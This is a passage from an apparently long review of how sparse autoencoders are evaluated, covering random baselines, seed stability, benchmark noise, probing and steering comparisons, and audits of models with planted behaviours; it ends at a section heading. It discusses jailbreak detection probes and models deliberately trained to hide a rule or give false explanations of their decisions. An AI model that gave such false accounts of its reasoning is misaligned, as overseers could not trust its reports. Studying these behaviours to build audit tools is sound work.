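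Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder. A label test depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so a high label score for these baselines doesn't mean that random features are interpretable. The frozen encoder is the fairer control for labels, and with it roughly 30% of BatchTopK features scored above 0.7. Trained features did far better, averaging 0.90, but an auditor who examines enough random features will still find some with sensible labels.

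The experiment therefore gives more reason to distrust the tests than to call trained SAEs random. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a rejection of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each test.

### SAEs trained on models that never learned anything

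Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the model instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. The copies are useless at predicting text. A language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE and used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage activate that feature.

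In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The team also ran the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by new random numbers every time the token appeared. The scores fell to around chance only in this control.

This suggests that high label scores can come from the text alone. An untrained network still passes on information about which token it received. An SAE can turn that information into a feature for the word "Nigeria", and the label "mentions of Nigeria" will predict its activations very well. The auditor could find such a feature even in an untrained lending model. Heap and colleagues offer a second explanation, supported by small simulations, that random networks may themselves make their inputs easier to describe with a few active features. They leave open which explanation matters more.

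Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, while most features in the randomised copies continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. In lending, a feature that responds to Nigerian passports, addresses in Lagos and salaries in naira would be better evidence of a learned concept than one that responds only to the word "Nigeria".

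The result is weaker for small models, where the gap in label scores between trained and random models was wider. An earlier study of one-layer models found that the scores did distinguish trained models from random ones, and another group found much more structure in models trained on chess games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that an average label score can't show whether SAEs find anything extra in trained models.

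### Whether features reappear when training is repeated

Random baselines test whether a score means anything, while repeated training tests whether a particular feature reappears when the SAE is trained from different random weights. The identifiability theorems give conditions under which two runs agree, but they don't establish how often real runs do.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared. For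 SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and even across nine SAEs, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

Overlap fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs had more overlap than TopK SAEs, even though TopK did so well on the artificial features. Some features without a match in the other SAE also had good labels. One, with a label score of 0.865, was for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest feature in the other SAE was unrelated, so an auditor who had trained only that SAE wouldn't have found it.

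In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features were more reproducible. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is probably higher partly because the model and dictionary were smaller and the matching rule was looser, comparing only decoder directions. Features also varied widely around the average, with many reappearing in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between.

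Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Word fragments came up more often in explanations of unstable features than in those of stable ones (38.9% versus 11.3%), and phrases came up less often (4.1% versus 32.0%). Given only the explanation, GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

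Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, as a group, covered much the same part of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Each run divided that part into different features. If a feature fails to reappear in a second SAE, its information may still be there, spread over several other features. An auditor should check for this before reporting that the information is absent.

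She can also estimate how stable the one feature she cares about is by training five more SAEs. A feature with a 50% chance of reappearing in each one will turn up in all five only about 3% of the time, so a nationality feature that appears in all five is unlikely to be an accident of the seed. It could still have the wrong label, as the mixed feature did in the earlier lending example.

Using less training data makes the disagreement between SAEs worse. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but 2% of the features passed a strict match with the reference. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was very close and 29% matched. Two SAEs trained on the full data would also disagree,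 so 100% isn't a realistic target. Label scores did not rise steadily with more data and in several settings were higher with less, so an auditor could not tell from reconstruction or label scores that an SAE trained on less data had found different features.

### Whether an ablation carries over to another SAE

Matching features by direction does not test whether they behave the same way. Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different tokens, and ablating them would then change the output differently.

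Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He ablated a feature, separately ablated its match in an SAE from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, δ and δ′:

error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

The sums run over a set of images, and a pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For example, if the second ablation changes the output in the same direction but half as much, the error is exactly 0.25 and the pair just passes.

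Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. None passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches. The test therefore doesn't pass just any pair, but these controls aren't demanding, because a random direction is unlikely to reproduce a specific change in the output.

Li could predict most of the outcomes with little computation. A rule based on the similarity of the two features' weights was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in any setting. A rule that compared what the two features added to the activations was wrong for at most 1.3%, though Li devised it after seeing the main results. An auditor of a loan model could use this comparison to choose features quickly for the full test, but she would first have to check that the same holds for text. She should still run the ablations for any feature she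 intends to report.

### Whether a feature is active on all the text that fits its label

A feature can pass all these checks and still miss many of the cases its label describes. The usual label tests draw their positive examples from text that activates the feature, so they don't measure how often it stays inactive on other text that fits the label.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write 10 new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They didn't give the model a label for the feature, so a vague label can't lower the sensitivity score.

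They applied this to one of Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with a million features. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. To check whether badly written passages caused the low scores, they had people rate some of the passages that had failed to activate well-labelled features, along with genuine activating passages, without telling them which were which. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages and 83% of the genuine ones indistinguishable from the real examples.

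Only about 6% of the well-labelled features were this unreliable, but the tested features were an easier group than an auditor would face. The test includes only features that have at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens and are still active when the examples are shortened. For SAEs of this size, these conditions excluded 79% of features, including the rare ones. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity.

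Rare features can also become less stable when more features are allowed to be active at once. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, reworded texts without changing their meaning and counted how often TopK features stayed active. Rare features in GPT-2 stayed active 64.5% of the time with 32 active features, 59.1% with 64 and 49.7% with 128. Reconstruction improved over the same range, and dictionary size made little difference. Common features were much more stable.

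As in attribution graphs, the instability occurs at the cutoff, where a larger budget brings competing scores closer together. Active features nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. Huang and colleagues raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points by adding a term to the training loss that keeps a text's active features ranked above the closest competing features when the wording changes. A rare feature can represent a particular wording, so it may be correct for some features to drop out when that wording changes.

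For a refused applicant, this could mean that "I fell behind on my card" activates the missed-payments feature but "my card payments were late" doesn't, even if the model gives both applications the same score. The auditor can check for this by rewording the application several times and reporting only the features that stay active. To judge whether a concept is absent, she needs to know the feature's sensitivity. If a nationality feature is active for only half of the applications that mention nationality, finding it inactive on one application is very weak evidence that the concept is absent.

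### Noise in the standard benchmark

Researchers usually compare SAEs using SAEBench, a public collection of tests that includes the label, probing and editing scores described above. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of its tests by running them repeatedly on the same SAE, checking whether scores improve as an SAE trains, and comparing scores with the truth on artificial data.

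For the first check, he ran each test five times on one of Google's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the test's random seed. For a difference between two single scores to be significant at the 95% level, it must exceed about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five scores. That standard deviation was 0.004 for label scores, so a difference below 0.016 is not significant.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
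|---|---|---|
| Probing with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated label score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |

These thresholds come from one SAE and cover only the noise of the test, so comparing two SAE designs also requires several training runs of each. The thresholds still help in interpreting the random-baseline results. The label scores of 0.90 and 0.88 for the trained and soft-frozen SAEs differ by slightly more than the threshold. The gap of 0.029 in one-feature probing between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder would be within the noise for single runs, and it wasn't significant across Korznikov and colleagues' three runs either.

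Two tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed outright. The first starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It ablates the features most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The second ablates the features tied to one class, such as one profession, and checks whether this harms that class's probe more than the others. When Chanin ablated 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better.

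On artificial data, Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, but the spurious correlation removal test ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features ablated, the test's scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how well the SAEs matched the true features. For targeted probe perturbation, the correlation was about zero at the test's usual setting. It was higher on features that the SAEs were too small to contain, the opposite of what a control should show. Chanin recommends against using either test. Auditors should be especially wary of them because bias removal and class-specific effects are what a lender would most like to demonstrate with an SAE.

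The remaining tests could separate very different SAEs but often could not separate similar ones. When Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each, only seven of 34 measurements showed differences between the variants clearly beyond chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measurements, a different variant scored best for each seed. The probing test with 113 datasets was the most reliable test that went beyond reconstruction. It was more reliable than the five-dataset version, which suggests that much of the noise comes from using too few examples.

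Chanin could not check label scores or causal editing against ground truth, because artificial features have no meaning to describe and there is no language model to edit. An auditor can therefore use the 0.016 threshold to judge whether two label scores differ, but not whether the SAE with the higher score has found more of what the model learned.

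## Comparisons on known concepts: classification and steering

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against one. They can instead test whether a simpler tool does a practical task better than the SAE. In most of these tests, researchers choose a concept in advance. In classification, the SAE helps detect the concept in a text, and in steering, it helps bring the concept into the model's output. The bank might use a classifier to flag applications that mention irregular income, or steering to make its refusal letters clearer.

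### Ordinary probes and SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the last token's activation at one layer. An ordinary probe classifies the text from that activation. Their SAE probe uses a few feature strengths instead:

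1. Pass the training activations through a public SAE.
2. For each feature, compare its average strength on the "yes" examples with its average strength on the "no" examples.
3. Keep the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the strengths of those features.

The team expected this to help when training data are poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less likely to learn noise. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

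Trying a dozen SAE probes and reporting the best test score could easily favour SAEs by chance. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods, who tries them all, picks the one with the highest AUC on validation examples, and records only that method's AUC on separate test examples. They did this with five ordinary methods, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks, and then again with SAE probes added.

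Giving a practitioner another method to choose from can make the result worse. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation examples and 0.89 on the test examples, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. A practitioner who picks the method with the higher validation AUC would use the SAE probe, and the test AUC would be 0.02 lower than with logistic regression. Something like this happened with plentiful, balanced data, where the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets and the average test AUC fell slightly.

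The team then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- Scarce data: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Class imbalance: between 5% and 95% of examples in the "yes" class.
- Label noise: up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- Shifted data: eight tasks whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language or named cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

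When training data was scarce or classes were imbalanced, the practitioner picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but average performance did not improve. With noisy labels or shifted data, validation performance does not reliably predict test performance, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was not meaningfully better at any level of label noise, and it did worse on shifted data.

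One feature shows why shifted data caused trouble. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. A bank that tested a "missed payments" feature only on English applications could likewise overlook missed payments in applications in other languages. The team also had a language model rank features by relevance, to drop the doubtful ones. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, far less than the shift had lowered it.

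### An advantage that shrank against a better baseline

Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, not just its strength on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%.

But the ordinary probe could still see only the last token. The team built a version that reads the whole text:

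score = Σₜ wₜ × (aₜ · v), with wₜ proportional to exp(aₜ · q)

Here aₜ is the activation of token t. The probe learns v, the direction it reads, and q, which determines how much weight each token gets. Once the practitioner could choose between last-token and whole-text versions of both kinds of probe, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from comparing a probe that used activations from the whole text with one that used only the last token's.

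SAE probes were more useful for checking the data. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one feature's predictions often differed from the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, they disputed 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, that single feature was more accurate than logistic regression. In another dataset, a punctuation feature distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop.

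The team found the same two problems with logistic regression by examining the sentences and tokens to which it responded most. The SAE still has a practical advantage, since public SAEs come with labelled features, and several separate features can reveal more than a single combined direction can. However, the labels need checking. One feature that detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

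Kantamneni and colleagues point out that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a dictionary of a model's true concepts might improve probes very little. They compared eight SAE designs published in 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had published many of the SAEs that other researchers use, tested SAEs on a task with an obvious safety use, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025, in a post on the forum LessWrong). The training data included some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The test used different jailbreaks, as well as harmless requests that looked harmful.

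An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and probes with only a few SAE features coped less well. The team had predicted the opposite, because a probe with few features would have less room to learn accidental patterns. The best single SAE feature did worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks, although training the SAE further on real chats narrowed the gap. Probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy on the new jailbreaks than the ordinary probe.

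The SAE had already helped improve the data used to train the ordinary probe. While inspecting features, the team noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. All the harmful prompts in the training data were instructions, so every question was harmless. The team removed this and similar patterns from the data before training either kind of probe. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have learned them and done worse on the test.

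The team can't say why no single feature captured harmful intent. The model may not represent it as one concept, in which case the ordinary probe combines many concepts and the SAE is working as intended. Or the model may have such a concept that the SAE failed to learn. A developer who only needs to detect harmful intent can use the ordinary probe either way, but an auditor can't tell from these results whether the model represents harmful intent as a single concept.

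Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that the experiment does not test whether SAEs represent concepts well. He argues that even a perfect SAE might not help a sparse probe generalize to new data. He thinks a fairer test would let a person read the labels and decide which features the probe may use. One of the researchers replied that a result close to the ordinary probe's would have been acceptable, but that the gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

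Marks is right that the experiment can't show whether the dictionary is accurate, but it shows which tool worked better for this job. The team became less enthusiastic about improving SAEs and turned to other research, citing this result, similar failures elsewhere and the shortage of clear successes. They still recommend SAEs for investigating puzzling model behaviour.

### Steering compared with prompting and training

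In 2024 Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until its chatbot mentioned the bridge in its answers. The demonstration attracted many researchers to SAEs, but Christopher Potts of Stanford points out that it included no comparison with asking the chatbot to mention the bridge.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that Potts co-authored, made that kind of comparison. A steered model must answer a request, such as where to go today, while bringing in a given concept, such as the bridge. A judge model gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), following the request (I) and fluency (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

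steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any part is zero, the whole score is zero. The rule matters because strong steering can fill the answer with the concept but make it incoherent or unrelated to the request. A fluent answer that follows the request but never mentions the bridge scores zero, and so does one that repeats "bridge" until it makes no sense.

According to the summary in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), prompting the model to include the concept and fine-tuning it on examples both beat SAE steering. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and prompting, also beat the SAE at detecting 500 concepts in text. Potts adds that no method that edits the model's internal state beat prompting on the basic steering task, so prompting also beat the supervised directions that were compared with SAEs.

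A bank that wants clearer refusal letters should therefore start by prompting the model for them. The result is less relevant to audits, because an auditor may steer to test whether a particular direction affects the output. Prompting can't test this, since it changes many activations at once.

### Choosing features by what they do to the output

The SAE method in AxBench amplified the feature that best predicted whether a concept was present in text. But a feature's effect on the output, like a neuron's, may differ from what activates it, so later researchers chose features by their effects.

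Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, amplify one feature at a time and measure how much the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens changes. They keep the features with the largest changes in either direction. They compared this with using all the sampled features and with an earlier "output score" by Arad and colleagues, which also selects features by their effect. The steering scores, on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, were:

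| Model | All sampled features | Chosen by output score | Chosen by change in next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Choosing features by their effect increased the scores by a factor of about two or more. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% overall. Their figure may be higher because they averaged the percentage gains of individual SAEs. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which could inflate the gain.

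Selection also changes the task, because it raises the average by dropping features that steer badly, along with their concepts. If the feature for "polite tone" is dropped, a bank that wants a polite tone doesn't benefit from better scores on the other features. Even the best average, 0.399, is low on a scale with a maximum of 2.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies to AxBench more directly. It labels SAE features using a different method from the one used for Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing these features. With the new labels, SAEs steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. If this result holds up, bad labels caused much of the SAEs' poor performance. It doesn't show that SAEs match prompting, but an SAE could save a developer from fine-tuning the model separately for each concept.

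### Whether SAEs with better labels steer better

Many developers assume that a feature people can understand is also one they can use to control a model. Wang and colleagues tested this at the level of whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on the three models in the table, with five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each an average label score and an average steering score. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ:

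τ = (pairs of SAEs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

τ was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (about 50 active features per token), where τ was 0.54. Among SAEs with about 520 active features per token, τ was −0.22, though this could easily be chance.

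Wang and colleagues then compared label scores with the percentage improvement each SAE got from feature selection. The correlation (τ) was −0.069, and its confidence interval included zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because an SAE can have a large percentage improvement simply because its original score was low. The result shows that label scores don't predict how much selection will help, but it doesn't show that the most effective features are hard to understand.

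### Separating concepts and suppressing them partially

SAEs do better when the competitor is the model's own neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how well each neuron or SAE feature separates the concepts in a dataset, such as types of news story or parts of speech. For k concepts, the score is

separation = √([H(all concepts together) − average H(each concept alone)] / log₂ k)

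where H is the entropy of the activation values, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose there are two concepts. A feature that is always on for sport and always off for business scores 1. A feature that is on half the time for each scores 0, because its value says nothing about the topic.

In Gemma-2-2B, SAE features separated concepts better than neurons did on all five datasets. On the dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the average score was 0.405 for neurons, 0.621 for an SAE with 16,000 features and 0.680 for one with 65,000. Part of this gain may come from sparsity, because any unit that activates only for one concept gets a score of 1. A feature that responds to only a handful of texts could get that score by chance.

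Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether the separation is useful for removing a concept. Switching off every feature that responds to a concept also damages other concepts that share those features. Their alternative reduces a feature's strength according to how strongly its current value points to the target concept:

new strength = (1 − probability of the concept given this strength) × old strength

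Suppose there are two concepts, and a strength of 5 is three times as likely for the target as for the other. The probability is then 0.75, so the strength falls to 1.25. A strength that is equally likely for both is halved, and strengths far outside the target's usual range stay the same.

The team measured precision as the loss of accuracy on the target concept minus the average loss on the other concepts. For news topics, partial suppression scored 0.347 on neurons and 0.601 on the larger SAE, and it harmed the model's general text prediction less on the SAE. Across 40 comparisons on accuracy and confidence, this form of partial suppression was more precise on SAE features than on neurons in 38, and an older form was more precise on SAE features in all 40. When the team switched features off completely, SAEs gave more precise results in only 19 of 40, about what chance would give. The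 results for a DeepSeek-R1 model followed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that SAE features are a better basis for removing concepts than single neurons, provided the suppression is partial. It also suggests that some ablations in other studies failed because they switched features off completely. But the "neurons" in this experiment are single numbers in a layer's hidden state, which have no special status, so they are a weak baseline. Partial suppression also needs labelled examples of every concept. An auditor could use those examples to train a probe or a supervised direction instead, and the experiment does not compare SAEs with either.

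### The case for using SAEs to find unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs often do worse than other methods in these comparisons, but argue that most of the comparisons test the wrong ability. Classification and steering test how well a method acts on a concept that someone has supplied. A probe for a named property is no use for discovery, where the method has to find the concept itself.

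The best evidence for SAEs comes from Movva and colleagues' study of what makes readers click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about surprise get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the simpler methods of prompting a language model or using topic models, and people judged its hypotheses more helpful. However, it explains a collection of texts rather than a model's decisions.

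The other main example concerns a model's own computation. Anthropic researchers studied a model that wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Using a method closely related to SAEs, they found that features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and experiments that changed the features supported the idea. Peng and colleagues also cite studies that used SAEs to find differences between model versions. One found that a larger model was better than a smaller one at using archaic spellings.

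They explain why faulty features do less harm in discovery. If a "surprise" feature is inactive on half the headlines about surprise, a classifier that uses it will fail on those headlines. A researcher looking for hypotheses can read the label, mark every headline for surprise by other means, and test the hypothesis without the SAE. In the lending case, a feature might suggest that the name of an applicant's university affects the score. The auditor can test this on applications that differ only in the university, which will usually expose a wrong label.

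But this check works only on concepts that researchers find through the SAE. If the dictionary has no feature for universities, it gives them no hypothesis about universities to test. The evidence on known concepts therefore matters for discovery too. A dictionary with no single feature for harmful intent, or with a "living room" feature that misses French, may have similar gaps where nobody has thought to look. Potts notes that a dictionary has a fixed size, and that nobody has shown that training reliably fills it with a model's most general or most common concepts. When a concept doesn't appear, researchers can't tell whether the model lacks it without changing and retraining the SAE, which is expensive. He puts the computing cost of training Google's public SAEs for Gemma 2 at more than $200,000.

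How serious the objection is depends on what the auditor wants to claim. Suppose ten details in an application act as hidden proxies for nationality, and the SAE helps her find five of them. If tests on matched applications confirm all five, those findings remain valid however many the SAE missed. But she can't report that there are only five, and if she finds none in another model, she can't report that it has none. The distinction between known and unknown concepts therefore supports using SAEs to discover hidden proxies, but not to show that a model has none.

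A poor result on a known concept also doesn't always mean that discovery would fail. In the harmful-intent experiment, a handful of features together came close to the ordinary probe, so the dictionary contained most of the information, spread across several features. Someone browsing those features might still have noticed violence or deception and investigated further. A concept that left no trace in any feature would be harder to find this way. The team also found that a probe on the SAE's reconstruction was usually slightly less accurate than one on the original activations, so some relevant information was missing from the reconstruction.

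Auditors can estimate how much a search misses by testing whether it finds concepts they already know about, without telling the searcher what those concepts are, as researchers do with planted behaviours. If the search finds 12 of 20 such concepts, auditors shouldn't assume that it finds nearly all the unknown ones. The rate for unknown concepts could even be below 60%, because known concepts are probably more common and easier to label. Auditors should test other search methods the same way, since Marks reports that an ordinary search of a model's training data by meaning did well in an exercise where SAEs had once looked especially impressive.

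Marks also describes a case between known and unknown concepts, in which an auditor knows what she is looking for but has no examples that isolate it. If every foreign applicant in the bank's records had also missed payments, a probe trained on those records couldn't separate nationality from missed payments. An SAE trained on more varied text might have a feature for each, which would let her suppress one and leave the other alone. Marks and his colleagues used this approach to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender when predicting people's professions. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well, which makes him less confident that the approach will succeed on harder cases.

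## Test audits of models with planted behaviour

An auditor who searches a model and finds nothing can't tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers therefore deliberately train a behaviour into a model, called a "model organism", and give it to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is. For example, a bank could train a copy of its lending model to refuse applicants who rent their homes, then count how often auditors discover this with an SAE and without one.

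Since the researchers know which behaviour was planted, they can mark each audit right or wrong and compare tools on the same model. The result shows whether a tool changes what the auditor concludes, which label scores and reconstruction scores do not show.

### What planting costs in realism

An undesired behaviour in a real model usually develops over long training on varied data. A planted behaviour usually comes from a short extra round of training on text almost entirely about that behaviour, either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. Such narrow training can leave traces in the activations that make the behaviour unusually easy to find. In the first draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found that white-box tools looked unrealistically effective on one type of model, so they retrained it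 with ten unrelated examples for each example that introduced the secret.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method matters. They built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion. For each quirk, they used seven training methods, one of which mixed the quirk into the data from a stage of the model's original training. They adjusted the training so almost all versions showed the quirk about equally often, because a stronger quirk would be easier to find with any tool.

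White-box tools still did much better on some versions than on others. The quirk was often harder to find when it had been part of the original training data, and generally much harder when the model had learned it by imitating the answers of another model with the quirk. No training method consistently produced the easiest models to audit across quirks and tools. The team also tried SAEs but left them out of the main comparison because they gave so little valid signal.

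How well a model performs may also affect how much tools reveal about its planted behaviour, though not always in the same direction. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, on models with planted clinical biases. Among models with a gender bias, the lens revealed less about the bias in those that kept more of the original model's chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). Among models with a race bias, it revealed more in those with higher accuracy on clinical tasks (0.49).

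Planting a behaviour can also add others that nobody intended. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, found that some of their models continued past the end of an answer and wrote the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the 11,060 audit transcripts they checked. They traced the fault to faulty training data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. An auditor who had reported the fault would have been right about the model but would have received no credit under the marking scheme. Planted behaviours are therefore better for measuring what an audit misses than for counting its false alarms.

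### Pando: predicting a model's decisions

If a model will describe its own rule when someone asks, an auditor who finds the rule with an SAE might have found it just as well without one. Zhong and colleagues designed Pando, their test of models that make yes/no decisions from ten named fields, to separate the two. The hidden rule, for instance on whether to buy a car, is a decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. The team trained three kinds of model:

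- Faithful: the model explains its decisions with the true rule.
- No explanation: the model learns only the decisions.
- False: the model decides by the true rule but confidently cites a different one, which uses none of the same fields.

There were 720 models, 20 for each combination of three kinds of explanation, four rule sizes and three scenarios. For each model, the auditor saw ten random inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool. A language model used this evidence to write a rule, and a second language model applied the rule to 90 other inputs.

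Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much white-box access can improve these predictions:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's decision on a new input X, D is the set of ten examples, V is the model's explanation and W is the tool's output. I is the information, in nats, that W adds about Y for someone who already has D, V and X (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the tool adds 0.02 nats, it can raise accuracy by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the explanation already gives the complete rule, the tool adds no information and the limit is zero.

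The limit assumes that the auditor makes the best possible use of the evidence. Under that assumption, a tool can never worsen her results, because she can ignore it. A real auditor may misread the tool's output and do worse than she would without it.

The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| What the auditor had besides the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
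| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When explanations were absent or false, attribution gave the gain of roughly 3 to 5 points already mentioned. SAE features never helped, and four other ways of selecting them did not reliably help either. Circuit tracing, which builds attribution graphs from transcoders, ranged from 2.3 points below the baseline to 0.5 above it. Asking the model worked best when its explanation was faithful but did harm when it was false.

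The gains from attribution are also modest when compared with the results of a simple program, which did about as well as gradients without using the model's internals. The program assumed the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among trees that fitted the ten examples. It scored 77.1% with no explanation and 78.5% with a false one. Real auditors don't know the form of the rule, so they couldn't rely on this method.

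Attribution helped auditors find which fields mattered, even where it improved accuracy only slightly. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields named in the auditor's rule with F1, a measure that penalises both missed fields and wrong ones. The score was 61.6% with no explanation, 63.2% with SAE features and 78.4% with relevance patching. For rules with four fields, relevance patching raised F1 by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6. An auditor can know that income and debts affect a loan decision without knowing how much income is enough.

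### Why the SAE features did not help

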